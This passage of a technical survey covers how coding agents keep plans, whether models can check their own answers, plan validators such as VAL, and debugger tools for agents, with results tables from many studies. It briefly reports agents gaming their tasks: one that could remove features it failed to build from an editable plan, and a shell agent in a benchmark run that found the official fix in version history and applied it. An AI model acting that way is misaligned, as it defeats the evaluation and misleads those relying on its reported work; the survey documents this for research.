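Commercial coding agents mostly use the simpler method of keeping the plan in files. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025) contains instructions for a plan that the agent must revise as it works. The plan must include a progress checklist, a section for surprises with evidence such as test output, a log of decisions with reasons, and a final review. If the agent changes the plan, it must update every affected section and explain the change in a note. The plan should be complete enough for an agent with no memory of the work to restart from it alone.

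OpenAI says a very similar document enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from one prompt. The section for surprises serves much the same purpose as Reflexion's saved lessons, but the agent fills it in without starting over. In the 25-hour run that Choi described, the plan file also held notes on past decisions, to stop the agent from switching back and forth between approaches.

An agent that can freely rewrite its plan can remove a feature that it fails to build. Anthropic made part of the plan harder to change. Its *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) covers projects that take several sessions. A first agent turns the user's request into a set of files, and later sessions build one feature at a time. AI Engineer (2026), in its account of a talk by Anthropic staff, lists the files: a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository and a setup script, along with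 flags that record whether each feature passes its tests. The team stored the feature list as JSON because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a later version from Anthropic with three agents. A planner expands a request of a few sentences into a specification, a generator builds the application and an evaluator tests it. Rajasekaran told the planner to avoid technical detail because one wrong detail could cause errors in everything built on it. Just before each stage of work, or sprint, the generator proposed the details of what to build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until they agreed. One sprint had 27 criteria, which the evaluator checked by clicking through the running application.

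Rajasekaran tested this on a request for a program that makes retro video games. A single agent built a program whose games ignored the player's input, while the three-agent harness built one with a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This is one developer's comparison on one request, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it does.

That version used Claude Opus 4.5. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran removed the sprints, and the generator still worked coherently for more than two hours. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. Part of the decomposition that had helped Opus 4.5 was therefore unnecessary for Opus 4.6. ADaPT makes a similar adjustment automatically by splitting only the tasks that the current executor fails to do, but Rajasekaran had to find the unnecessary part by hand, removing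 one component at a time.

Current products also save earlier states. In September 2025, Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code that let the user restore earlier versions of the code, the conversation or both, though they don't cover changes made by shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, each user prompt creates a checkpoint, and the program keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent. An hours-long run from a single prompt would therefore have a checkpoint only at its start. To undo part of such a run, the agent needs its own Git commits, which is one reason OpenAI instructs agents to commit often.

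Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that records every event in a log outside the model's context. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event. The agent can also reread the events that led up to a particular moment, even after the harness has shortened the context to save space.

### Ought's fifth condition

Ought's fifth condition was that decomposition, debugging and iteration could happen while a task runs. Agents have met the requirement for decomposition. ADaPT divided tasks during a run in 2023, and Codex can now add to and reorganise a plan over several hours. Agents have also met much of the requirement for iteration, since AdaPlanner could resume from a failed step and coding agents routinely fix a failed check before continuing.

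Debugging has made less progress. In Reflexion, the model explains its failure but acts on the explanation without testing it. AdaPlanner gives the model a short status report and asks for a new plan, while ADaPT doesn't look for a cause. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, collected descriptions of agents from research papers and found that "reflecting" usually meant thinking about past behaviour rather than fixing it. Coding agents have better evidence from tests and logs, but they still have to work out which step caused the failure.

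Ought wanted to weaken the boundary between design and execution. Self-programmed execution removes it almost entirely, but the models O'Connor tested made little use of this.

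## Whether a model can notice its own errors without an outside check

Experiments in late 2023 and 2024 mostly went against the idea that a model can find its own mistakes by rereading its answer. Reflexion's written lessons had already failed to help with programming when the agent had no tests to run. Many researchers in 2023 still expected rereading to work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that failed to solve a problem might still see that its attempt was wrong. An agent could then debug its own plan even on tasks without tests.

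### Reasoning without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied what they call *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its answer without outside information. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In a second version, the program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as the model was right.

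| Model and benchmark | First answer | After two rounds alone | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school maths problems) | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

A little algebra explains why a good model can lose so much. Let a be the accuracy of the first answer, f the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after the review is

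a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

so a review helps only if (1 − a)f is greater than ab. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, where a is 0.955, f would have to be more than 21 times b. The answer key makes b zero, so accuracy can't fall. On multiple-choice questions it also eliminates an option each time the model is wrong, which helps even if the model learns nothing from its mistake.

Huang and colleagues also looked at why earlier papers had reported gains. Reflexion had used correct answers to guide its retries on HotpotQA. Another method, in which several copies of a model debated maths problems, reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, but taking the majority answer from nine separate responses gave 88.2%. A third method had improved results on a constrained-writing task, but its review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues added those instructions to the first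 prompt, the model's initial answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

### How a validator checks a plan

Planning puzzles allow a stricter test because a conventional program can check any proposed plan. Researchers describe these puzzles in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL file lists the available actions, the *preconditions* that must be true before each action, and the action's *effects*. A *plan validator* such as VAL starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time. If an action's preconditions hold, the validator updates the state with its effects. If they don't, it rejects the plan.

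In the puzzle called Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A plausible plan is to build the tower from the bottom, but it fails at the third step:

| Action | Preconditions | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up B | B is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | All true; the hand now holds B |
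| Put B on C | The hand holds B; nothing is on C | All true; B is now on C |
| Pick up A | A is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | False, because C is on A |
| Put A on B | Not reached | Plan rejected |

VAL would report that the third action fails because its precondition, that nothing is on A, is unmet. If every action were possible but the final arrangement were wrong, VAL would list the unmet goals. The planner has to find the repair, which in this case is to move C to the table first. VAL also relies on the PDDL file, so if the file omitted the rule that a block must be clear before the hand can lift it, VAL would approve this plan.

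### GPT-4 as its own critic

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. It solved 40 on the first attempt. When GPT-4 also criticised each plan under a separate prompt, for up to 15 rounds, it solved 55. With the external plan validator VAL as the critic, it solved 88. Valmeekam and colleagues note that the gain from self-criticism may have come partly from the extra attempts.

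GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans that the self-critique loop ended with. This share overstates how often it misjudged a single plan, because the loop stops at the first approval, so any invalid plan it approves becomes the final one. When Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested the critic separately on 500 Blocksworld plans in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, it approved 64 of the 345 invalid ones, or 18.6%. Repeated checking makes even this modest error rate much more harmful, since a critic with that rate would approve at least one of five invalid plans 64% of the time if its errors were independent.

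Stechly and colleagues ran the same kind of loop on three more puzzles. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Graph colouring requires colouring points so that no two linked points have the same colour. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names for the actions and facts.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Sound verifier as critic | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted | Right solutions GPT-4 rejected |
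|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

A *sound* verifier never accepts a wrong solution, and those in these experiments also accepted every right one. The table's fourth column shows the results when GPT-4 was given the first error the verifier found. Self-criticism lowered accuracy on every puzzle except Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the critic rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded correct answers and often ended with a wrong one. Its criticisms also mentioned links that weren't in the graph. In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

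In another condition, GPT-4 received the same question up to 15 times, with no feedback, until the verifier accepted an answer. It solved 40% of the graph colouring problems this way, slightly more than with any form of criticism. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little and that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a sound verifier.

Their Blocksworld results don't fit that conclusion well. GPT-4 solved 68% of the problems with no feedback, 60% when the verifier's feedback was only that the last plan was wrong, and 87% when the feedback identified the first faulty action. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a difference in the same direction, from 74% to 86%, on 50 problems. For plans made of dependent steps, feedback on where the plan failed seems to have helped the model.

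### LLM-Modulo: the model proposes and critics decide

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, turned these findings into a design. They argue that language models retrieve approximate knowledge and can't guarantee a correct plan or a correct check. But models are good at suggesting candidates, so the design divides the work as follows:

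- **The model** proposes plans, translates them into the formats that the critics need and helps people to write the domain description.
- **Hard critics** check correctness. A hard critic can be VAL, a set of unit tests, a simulator or a budget calculation, and all of them must accept a plan before the system returns it.
- **Soft critics** judge matters such as style and the user's preferences. These can be language models.
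- **A controller** combines the critics' objections into the next prompt.
- **People** check the domain description once for each domain and clarify the request once for each problem.

People stay out of the repeated prompting, partly because it would take too much of their time. They might also unknowingly steer the model to the answer and then credit the model with finding it.

Such a system returns only plans that pass its hard critics' checks for correctness, but the model may never propose one. With VAL as the critic, GPT-4 reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% on Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane. On Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%, because it rarely proposed a plausible plan. On a travel-planning benchmark, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a success rate of 0.7% with the best prompting methods. Adding critics for budgets and other constraints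 raised performance about sixfold.

With light human supervision, the model listed the kinds of critic needed for the travel benchmark and wrote working code for several of them. A model that can't be trusted to judge each plan may therefore still be able to write a check that a person can inspect once and a computer can apply to every plan.

### Tools as a source of new information

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had already given models tools for reviewing their own answers. For factual questions, the model wrote search queries and read extracts from Google's results. For maths, it wrote a Python program and saw the output or error message. When the task was to make text less offensive, it received a toxicity score from Perspective API, an online service. In each case the model used this information to write a criticism of its answer, then revised the answer.

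Gou and colleagues also ran the method without the tools, so the model had to produce the evidence itself. On a score that measures word overlap with the correct answer, ChatGPT gained an average of 7.7 points across three question-answering benchmarks with search and 2.3 without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.6 points with search and nothing without it. The probability of toxic output fell from 19.2% to 4.0% with the API, but rose to 22.3% when ChatGPT rated its own text. Because the same API also measured the final result, this experiment mainly shows that the model could get better scores from the API after seeing its earlier scores.

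The maths results are more favourable to self-review. On word problems that involve tables, ChatGPT improved from 75% to 89% with the Python interpreter and to 87% without it. On GSM8K, it rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. This may be because the model can reread a faulty program to look for the error, whereas rereading an answer can't supply a fact it doesn't know.

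### Training a model to correct itself

Huang and colleagues tested models that had no special training in self-correction. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train the skill directly. They first fine-tuned a model on examples of successful corrections, but this helped little. The model learned to fix mistakes like those in the examples, but not the new ones it made after training. It also tended to give its best answer first and then change almost nothing.

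Their method, SCoRe, has the model practise on its own mistakes in two stages. In the first stage, training rewards a correct second answer while penalising changes to how the model gives its first. This teaches the model to treat the second attempt as a separate task. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The bonus is α when the model changes a wrong answer to a right one, −α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and zero when both answers are right or both are wrong.

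Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Before training with SCoRe, the model's accuracy fell from 52.6% on its first answer to 41.4% on its second. After training, it rose from 60.0% on the first answer to 64.4% on the second. The loss became a gain mostly because the trained model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of the problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose from 4.6% to 5.8%.

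After training, Gemini 1.0 Pro fixed 15.2% of the programming problems in HumanEval, up from 7.9%, and its accuracy improved by 12.2 points between its first and second attempts.

The model trained with SCoRe receives no hint about whether its first answer was right, so its corrections are real cases of intrinsic self-correction. But SCoRe still needs an outside check during training, when a program must mark every practice answer. Moving the check from use to training is a practical advantage only for skills that developers can mark automatically. The researchers trained just one round of correction, so later rounds may work less well.

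### Later models as plan validators

By 2025, prompting alone could produce large gains on the same planning puzzles. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested models from October 2024 with up to ten rounds of self-criticism. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a validator. On Logistics, it improved from 60.7% to 93.2%. On Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve.

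The prompt had the model check each action itself, as VAL does, by looking up the preconditions, deciding whether they held and writing out the new state. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of this prompt in turn and tested each version on problems with three to seven blocks. Gemini solved about 56% of these problems on the first attempt, and the full prompt raised accuracy to 79.5%. Removing the domain rules from the review prompt lowered accuracy to 74.4%, and removing the numbered procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt merely asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning about it, accuracy was 57.5%, almost the same as on the first attempt.

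These results refute the stronger claim that language models can't check plans at all, but the prompt gave the model every rule of the puzzle, and those rules alone determined whether a plan was correct. For the best Blocksworld result, the prompt also included worked examples of checking, selected so that they agreed with a PDDL validator, and the model took a majority vote over five reviews. On the larger problems, a real validator did much better, at 92.7%. The model's usual mistake was to approve a faulty plan.

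### Wrong results without an error message

An agent that books travel or moves files rarely has a complete list of rules, so it has to judge from its tool results whether something has gone wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested this in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks, with simulated services for trading, messaging, travel booking and similar work. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways, and later calls worked normally unless the fault had removed the tool.

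Three of the faults produced an explicit error: the call timed out, the tool was missing, or a parameter had a new name. In the fourth, the call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item. Another model, which wasn't told whether a fault had occurred, then judged from the agent's next message whether it had treated the result as a problem.

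| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Whether agents noticed a fault depended on the error message. They noticed the three visible faults at nearly the same rate, even though these call for quite different responses. They noticed wrong values far less often, though still more often than they reported problems that weren't there.

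The last column should be read with care because two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The measure also covers only the state of the simulated services, not what the agent tells the user, so it doesn't capture errors such as reading out a wrong account balance.

Kraishan compared three reasoning models with *instruct* versions, which come from the same families but act without long deliberation. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered 2.4 points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

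This is weaker evidence than the results on error messages. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference in both noticing and acting. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. An agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it, which could penalise reasoning models if they check their work before writing a visible reply. None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

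Kraishan also added an instruction to check, after every call, whether the result was as expected. The Claude pair that received it detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. Bohnet and colleagues had gained more than 20 points by telling a model to verify each step, but their prompt gave it rules to verify against. A model working on Blocksworld can look up whether a block must be clear, while an agent that receives a plausible share price often has nothing to compare it with.

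### DARC: a fixed diagnosis for each kind of task

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*, start from the advantage that programming agents have. A compiler error, a failed test and a timeout each suggest a different repair, while many other tasks report only that the agent failed. Their method, DARC, uses failures on practice tasks to work out in advance which repairs are likely to help:

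1. Run the agent on development tasks and record how it fails.
2. Have a language model assign one main type of failure to the whole family of tasks, and exclude repairs that don't address it.
3. Try each remaining repair on training tasks, recording its success and cost.
4. Score short sequences of repairs by their success rate, minus a penalty for cost above a free allowance.
5. Fix the best sequence before testing, and during testing try the next repair only when the previous one has failed.

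Wang and colleagues applied this to household tasks in ALFWorld, simulated apps in AppWorld, and the extraction of tags and formulas from financial reports. The table gives average scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. "Playbook" in the table refers to ACE, a rival method that builds one broad set of advice from training feedback.

| Domain | Diagnosis | Permitted repairs | Base agent | Playbook | DARC |
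|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Invalid actions | A ranked shortlist of possible commands | 40.1% | 52.2% | 91.9% |
| AppWorld | Missing procedures | Instructions for using the apps together | 18.3% | 45.3% | 74.9% |
| Finance | Wrong output format | Similar worked examples | 38.0% | 80.5% | 94.5% |

The gains are large, but the diagnosis accounts for less of them than you would expect from the method's name. In finance, giving the model one similar example for every question already produced 93.0%. In ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues ran the same search over all the available repairs without a diagnosis and reached 98.5%, which was not significantly different from the 99.3% they reached by searching only the repairs the diagnosis permitted. The diagnosis did reduce the number of repair sequences to consider from 400 to 40.

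In ALFWorld, the agent also did much better only when it had both the recovery instructions and the shortlist. The base agent solved 53 of 134 games. It solved 52 with the instructions alone, 58 with the shortlist alone, and 119 with both. The instructions alone led the agent to attempt more actions that were impossible in its current position. A fixed scoring rule supplied the shortlist, but the model still had to choose from it, since a program that always took the top-ranked command solved only about 40% of the games.

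DARC assigns one diagnosis to a whole family of tasks and doesn't revise it for a particular failure. If an AppWorld agent has the right procedure but formats its answer incorrectly, DARC still offers it more procedures. In AppWorld, the system also relies on the benchmark's verifier to determine that its first attempt has failed and that it should try another source. Real user requests would seldom come with such a verifier. DARC also did not always perform best, completing 65.5% of tasks on AppWorld's harder test set with the model Qwen3.5-27B, while ACE completed 74.6%.

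### What has to come from outside

The planning experiments separate several kinds of information a tool can provide. A simple valid-or-invalid verdict prevents the system from accepting a wrong plan or discarding a right one. VAL also shows where the plan fails and which condition was not met, while a search engine can add facts that were in neither the question nor the model. The model chooses what to search for, interprets the result and proposes the repair. Given explicit rules, newer models can also do much of the checking, though less reliably than a program applying the same rules.

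The *Blow Out* program had no written rules for checking its searches. Its second search ran normally and returned a list of pages, so it produced no error message. A simple check could compare the two queries and raise an error if the second added no new search terms. Kraishan recommends this kind of validation at the point where a value enters the agent's context. The comparison can be automated, but someone must first decide that the second query should contain something new, and the model must still work out what to add.

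A model can write its own checks in code, as AdaPlanner's model did with assertions. These checks work best against slips, because the computer applies the condition even when the model has lost track of it. They protect less against a misunderstanding of the task, which can affect both the check and the plan.

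## Debuggers and inspection tools that models can call

When a failed check shows only that something went wrong, a programmer may open a debugger to see the values the program was using. Since 2023, researchers have given models the same kind of information and measured whether they fixed more bugs. Nearly all of these experiments involve bugs in ordinary code. They are relevant to task decomposition only when the plan is code, or when finding a bug takes so many steps that the model has to plan the search.

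### A short debugging session

Python comes with a command-line debugger called pdb. To make it callable, a harness starts pdb on the failing program, passes on the commands that the model writes and returns whatever pdb prints. The main commands are:

- `b` sets a breakpoint, a line where the program should pause.
- `c` continues to the next breakpoint.
- `n` runs the next line.
- `s` steps into a function that the line calls.
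- `p` prints the value of an expression.

Yuan, Moss and colleagues (2025) present *debug-gym*, an environment for testing agents with such tools, and show a session on a short program that downloads a table of the Titanic's passengers and should print the median fare. The program tries to read a column called "Price" and crashes with a long error message that ends by naming "Price" as the missing key.

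| Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|
| `b 10` | pdb confirms a breakpoint at line 10, which computes the median |
| `c` | The program runs as far as line 10, and pdb prints that line |
| `p df.columns` | pdb lists the table's 14 columns, one of which is "prix" |
| Change the column name in line 10 to "prix" | The program runs and prints 14.4542 |

The error message named the missing column but none of the columns that existed. Those names were in the downloaded file, so rereading the code wouldn't have helped. A debugger can also show which branch a program took, which function passed on a bad value, or whether the program reached a certain line.

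But the agent could also have got the column names by adding a print statement and running the program again. The later experiments mainly test whether a debugger gives an agent anything it can't get from print statements.

### Self-Debugging and LDB

Xinyun Chen and colleagues published Self-Debugging, the earliest of these methods, in 2023. The model explains its code line by line, compares the explanation with what happened when the code ran, and then rewrites the code, but it doesn't control a debugger. Programmers call explaining code this way rubber duck debugging, because some explain theirs to a toy duck. In another version, the model predicts each step of the program's execution without running it.

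LDB, published in 2024 by Li Zhong, Zilong Wang and Jingbo Shang, divides a program into small blocks, runs it, and gives the model the actual values of the variables after each block. The model can't choose which values to see, so on a long run it may receive a lot of irrelevant data.

### debug-gym and the delayed debugger

Yuan and colleagues compared three agents. The first could view files, edit them and run the tests. The second could also use pdb. The third, debug(5), received pdb only after its fifth edit. The idea of delaying access came from short programming exercises, on which the first few edits produced most of the successes and the last few produced almost none. Each agent could take at most 50 steps and make at most ten edits per task. The table shows average success rates over three runs on SWE-bench Lite, whose tasks are real issues from Python projects.

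| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

On the short exercises, the debugger made no clear difference, though GPT-4o did worse with it. Yuan and colleagues also wrote ten small buggy programs that people would like to examine in a debugger. On these, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.7% without pdb, 36.7% with pdb from the start, and 66.7% when pdb was added late.

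The gains on SWE-bench Lite are large, but the agent without a debugger could not easily investigate anything. It had no shell, so to print a variable it had to edit a file, which used up one of its ten edits. Without a debugger, most of the models mainly kept editing, and only Claude spent much of its time looking through files. Some of the gain may therefore come from being able to inspect the program without using up an edit, which a shell would also have allowed. Microsoft's *Debug-gym*, a later page on the project, describes a tool set that includes a shell.

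Yuan and colleagues found that the models issued pdb commands without a clear strategy on the exercises. They thought this was probably because training data contains few records of people debugging step by step.

### InspectCoder: trying a repair in the paused program

*InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits debugging between two agents. An inspector operates the debugger and reports the cause of the bug, and a coder writes a patch from the report. The inspector can also change values while the program is paused.

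In one example, a program crashed while converting a group of strings to integers. The inspector paused it at that line and printed the group, which contained a single item, an inner group holding the strings "1", "2" and "3". The inspector then did a small-scale replay by flattening the group inside the paused program and letting the program continue. The program finished without an error, so the inspector recommended making the same change in the source code.

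Wang and colleagues tested the system on programs that the model Qwen2.5-Max had got wrong. They took 607 from BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, and 151 from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The same model then had up to five attempts to fix each program.

| Method | BigCodeBench programs fixed | LiveCodeBench programs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from the error message alone | 8.7% | 3.3% |
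| Self-Debugging, explaining the code | 57.0% | 5.3% |
| Self-Debugging, predicting the execution | 58.3% | 6.6% |
| LDB, values after each block | 64.6% | 7.9% |
| InspectCoder | 67.9% | 12.6% |
| InspectCoder with a model imitating the debugger | 58.9% | 7.9% |
| InspectCoder with plain pdb | 25.7% | 4.1% |

The improvement over LDB on LiveCodeBench is seven more programs out of 151, which Wang and colleagues describe as a 60% improvement. On BigCodeBench it is 20 more out of 607. These results come from one run of each method, so the lead over LDB is not very secure.

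The last two rows show larger differences. When a model made up the debugger's replies, the system did about as well as Self-Debugging with predicted execution, so the real values seem to have helped. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) tries to improve such imitation by training models on records of debugger sessions to predict the program's next state after each command. This could be useful for programs that won't run.

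InspectCoder puts a layer of code between the model and pdb that keeps track of the session, blocks invalid commands and shortens the output. With plain pdb instead, the model did much worse than with no debugger. It gave commands that were invalid at that point in the session, such as setting a breakpoint after the program had crashed, and had trouble with pdb's long output.

### Debug2Fix: a subagent for the debugger

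*Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, February 2026) found that an agent may ignore a debugger. Garg and Huang simplified the debugger's commands and combined all the startup steps into one tool, because exposing the steps separately had caused timeouts and other failures. They then gave the tools directly to a coding agent that already had a shell.

In another version, only a subagent had the tools. The main agent sent it a failing test and a question about the running program, such as the value of a variable at a certain line. The subagent spent up to 25 steps in the debugger and returned an answer with its evidence. It couldn't edit files. A further version also blocked the main agent from editing until it had consulted the subagent. The table shows the share of 186 Java bugs that each version fixed.

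| Version | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debugger | 60.2% | 71.0% | 75.7% |
| Debugger tools given directly | 60.8% | 70.4% | 64.5% |
| Debugging subagent | 64.0% | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Debugging subagent, editing blocked until first use | 73.1% | 82.3% | 85.5% |

With direct access, the agent called a debugging tool on only 17 of the 186 bugs. It fixed 14 of those 17, while the agent without a debugger fixed 11. Debugging itself therefore probably did not cause Sonnet's 11-point drop. The additional tool descriptions may have distracted the model, or the drop may be partly due to chance, since Garg and Huang ran each version only once.

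Agents consulted the subagent on 65% to 70% of the Java bugs when they had a choice, and on about 99% when they couldn't edit without consulting it. They consulted it less often on 400 Python tasks, where Garg and Huang left the choice to the model. GPT-5 consulted the subagent on 61% of these tasks and gained 5.0 points, Haiku on 33% and gained 4.2, and Sonnet on 8% and gained 0.8.

Blocking edits makes the agent use the debugger and also makes it investigate before changing anything. Garg and Huang didn't test a version that unlocked editing after some other investigation, such as running the failing test. The full system also used more computation. For GPT-5, tokens per bug nearly tripled, from 347,000 to 995,000. For Sonnet, they rose by only 13%, so extra computation is less likely to explain its gain of almost ten points.

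Garg and Huang also examined 50 Java bugs that GPT-5 failed to fix with the full system. In 18 cases, the debugger couldn't start, usually because the project wouldn't build or the test exited too early. In another 17, the subagent answered the question correctly, but the main agent still wrote a wrong or incomplete fix.

### A record of each function call

According to Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, the trouble with pdb is that it gives too little information at a time. A person can press a key to move one line forward, but an agent needs a full model call for each command. Their Agent-centric Debugging Interface (ADI), published in April 2026, instead returns a summary of an entire function call. It contains:

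- the values passed to the function and the function that called it
- each line that ran, in order
- the variables that each line created or changed
- the value that the function returned, or the error that ended it

The agent can set a conditional breakpoint on a function, so that it sees only the calls that meet the condition. It can move forwards or backwards between those calls, go to a function's caller, display a tree of the calls that followed, or run a test statement at a chosen line. To keep the text short, ADI records only the first and last passes through a long loop.

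Xiang and colleagues illustrate this with a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. One function is supposed to show which of a model's inputs affect which outputs. For nested models, it returned a wrong table without raising an error. An agent using plain pdb exchanged 29 commands and replies with the debugger without clear progress. ADI's record of a call to one helper function shows a line filling part of an array with ones when it should have copied the values the function had received.

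On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, a basic Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent with a shell solved 275 tasks at an average cost of $1.02. Adding plain pdb raised this to 279 tasks at $1.62, and adding ADI raised it to 319 tasks at $1.28. The agent with pdb tried to use it on 191 tasks and gave up on debugging in 53% of them.

Weaker models gained less from ADI. GPT-4o went from 163 tasks to 181, and Qwen3 from 146 to 157. Qwen3 called ADI on only 28% of the tasks, while Claude called it on 71%.

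This is good evidence that an inspection tool can help an agent that already has a shell. The agent with ADI solved 62 tasks that the basic agent missed. Its total was 44 higher, so the basic agent must have solved 18 tasks that the ADI agent missed. A difference of 62 to 18 is too large to be due to chance. But one run of each agent doesn't show which of the 62 tasks needed ADI, because the basic agent would probably have solved some of them on a second run.

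### Training models to use a debugger

Better interfaces make up for models' lack of practice with debuggers. SWE-PDB, a 2026 project by Jiaxing Liu, Xing Hu and Xin Xia, instead trained models to use pdb. According to the summary in *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026), models without this training seldom used the commands for inspecting a running program, and training significantly improved both their use of pdb and their success at fixing bugs.

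Ought's fourth condition for automation was that models could use developer tools and learn to diagnose with them. Debug-gym and Debug2Fix gave models access to the tools, and SWE-PDB is evidence that models can learn to use them better.

### A shell against a debugger

Most of these studies added a debugger to an agent, often along with a subagent or new instructions, which makes it hard to know what caused a gain. Magnuson and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by building two agents that differed mainly in how they could examine a running program. One could run any shell command, while the other had a pdb session and a restricted way to run Python scripts, but no shell. Both had the same prompts and tools for reading files, editing and running tests.

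Both agents attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified three times with each of two open-weight models, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A run could last up to ten rounds of 50 turns. At the end of each round, the agent wrote a summary and continued with a fresh context.

The debugger agent couldn't edit a file until one debugger command had succeeded in that round. The researchers added this rule, adapted from Debug2Fix, because the agent had been editing repeatedly without ever looking at the program's state. They also removed the project's version history from the test environment because, in an early run, the shell agent had found the official fix there and applied it.

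| Runs | Nemotron | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| One shell run | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| One debugger run | 49.6% | 40.3% |
| Two shell runs | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| One shell run and one debugger run | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| Two debugger runs | 55.9% | 47.8% |

For a pair of runs, the table shows how often at least one succeeded. The shell agent did better than the debugger agent with both models. Two shell runs also did better than one shell run and one debugger run at every limit on the number of rounds. GPT-OSS used about twice as many tokens per solved task with the debugger as with the shell.

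Magnuson and colleagues then tested an agent with both a shell and pdb. It solved 58.1% of the tasks with Nemotron and 57.9% with GPT-OSS, slightly more than the shell agent. The debugger agent therefore scored low because it had no shell, and pdb itself did little harm. Xiang and colleagues found much the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 55.0% of these tasks with a shell and 55.8% with a shell and pdb. With ADI it solved 63.8%, so the small effect of pdb doesn't show that inspection tools in general are useless to an agent with a shell.

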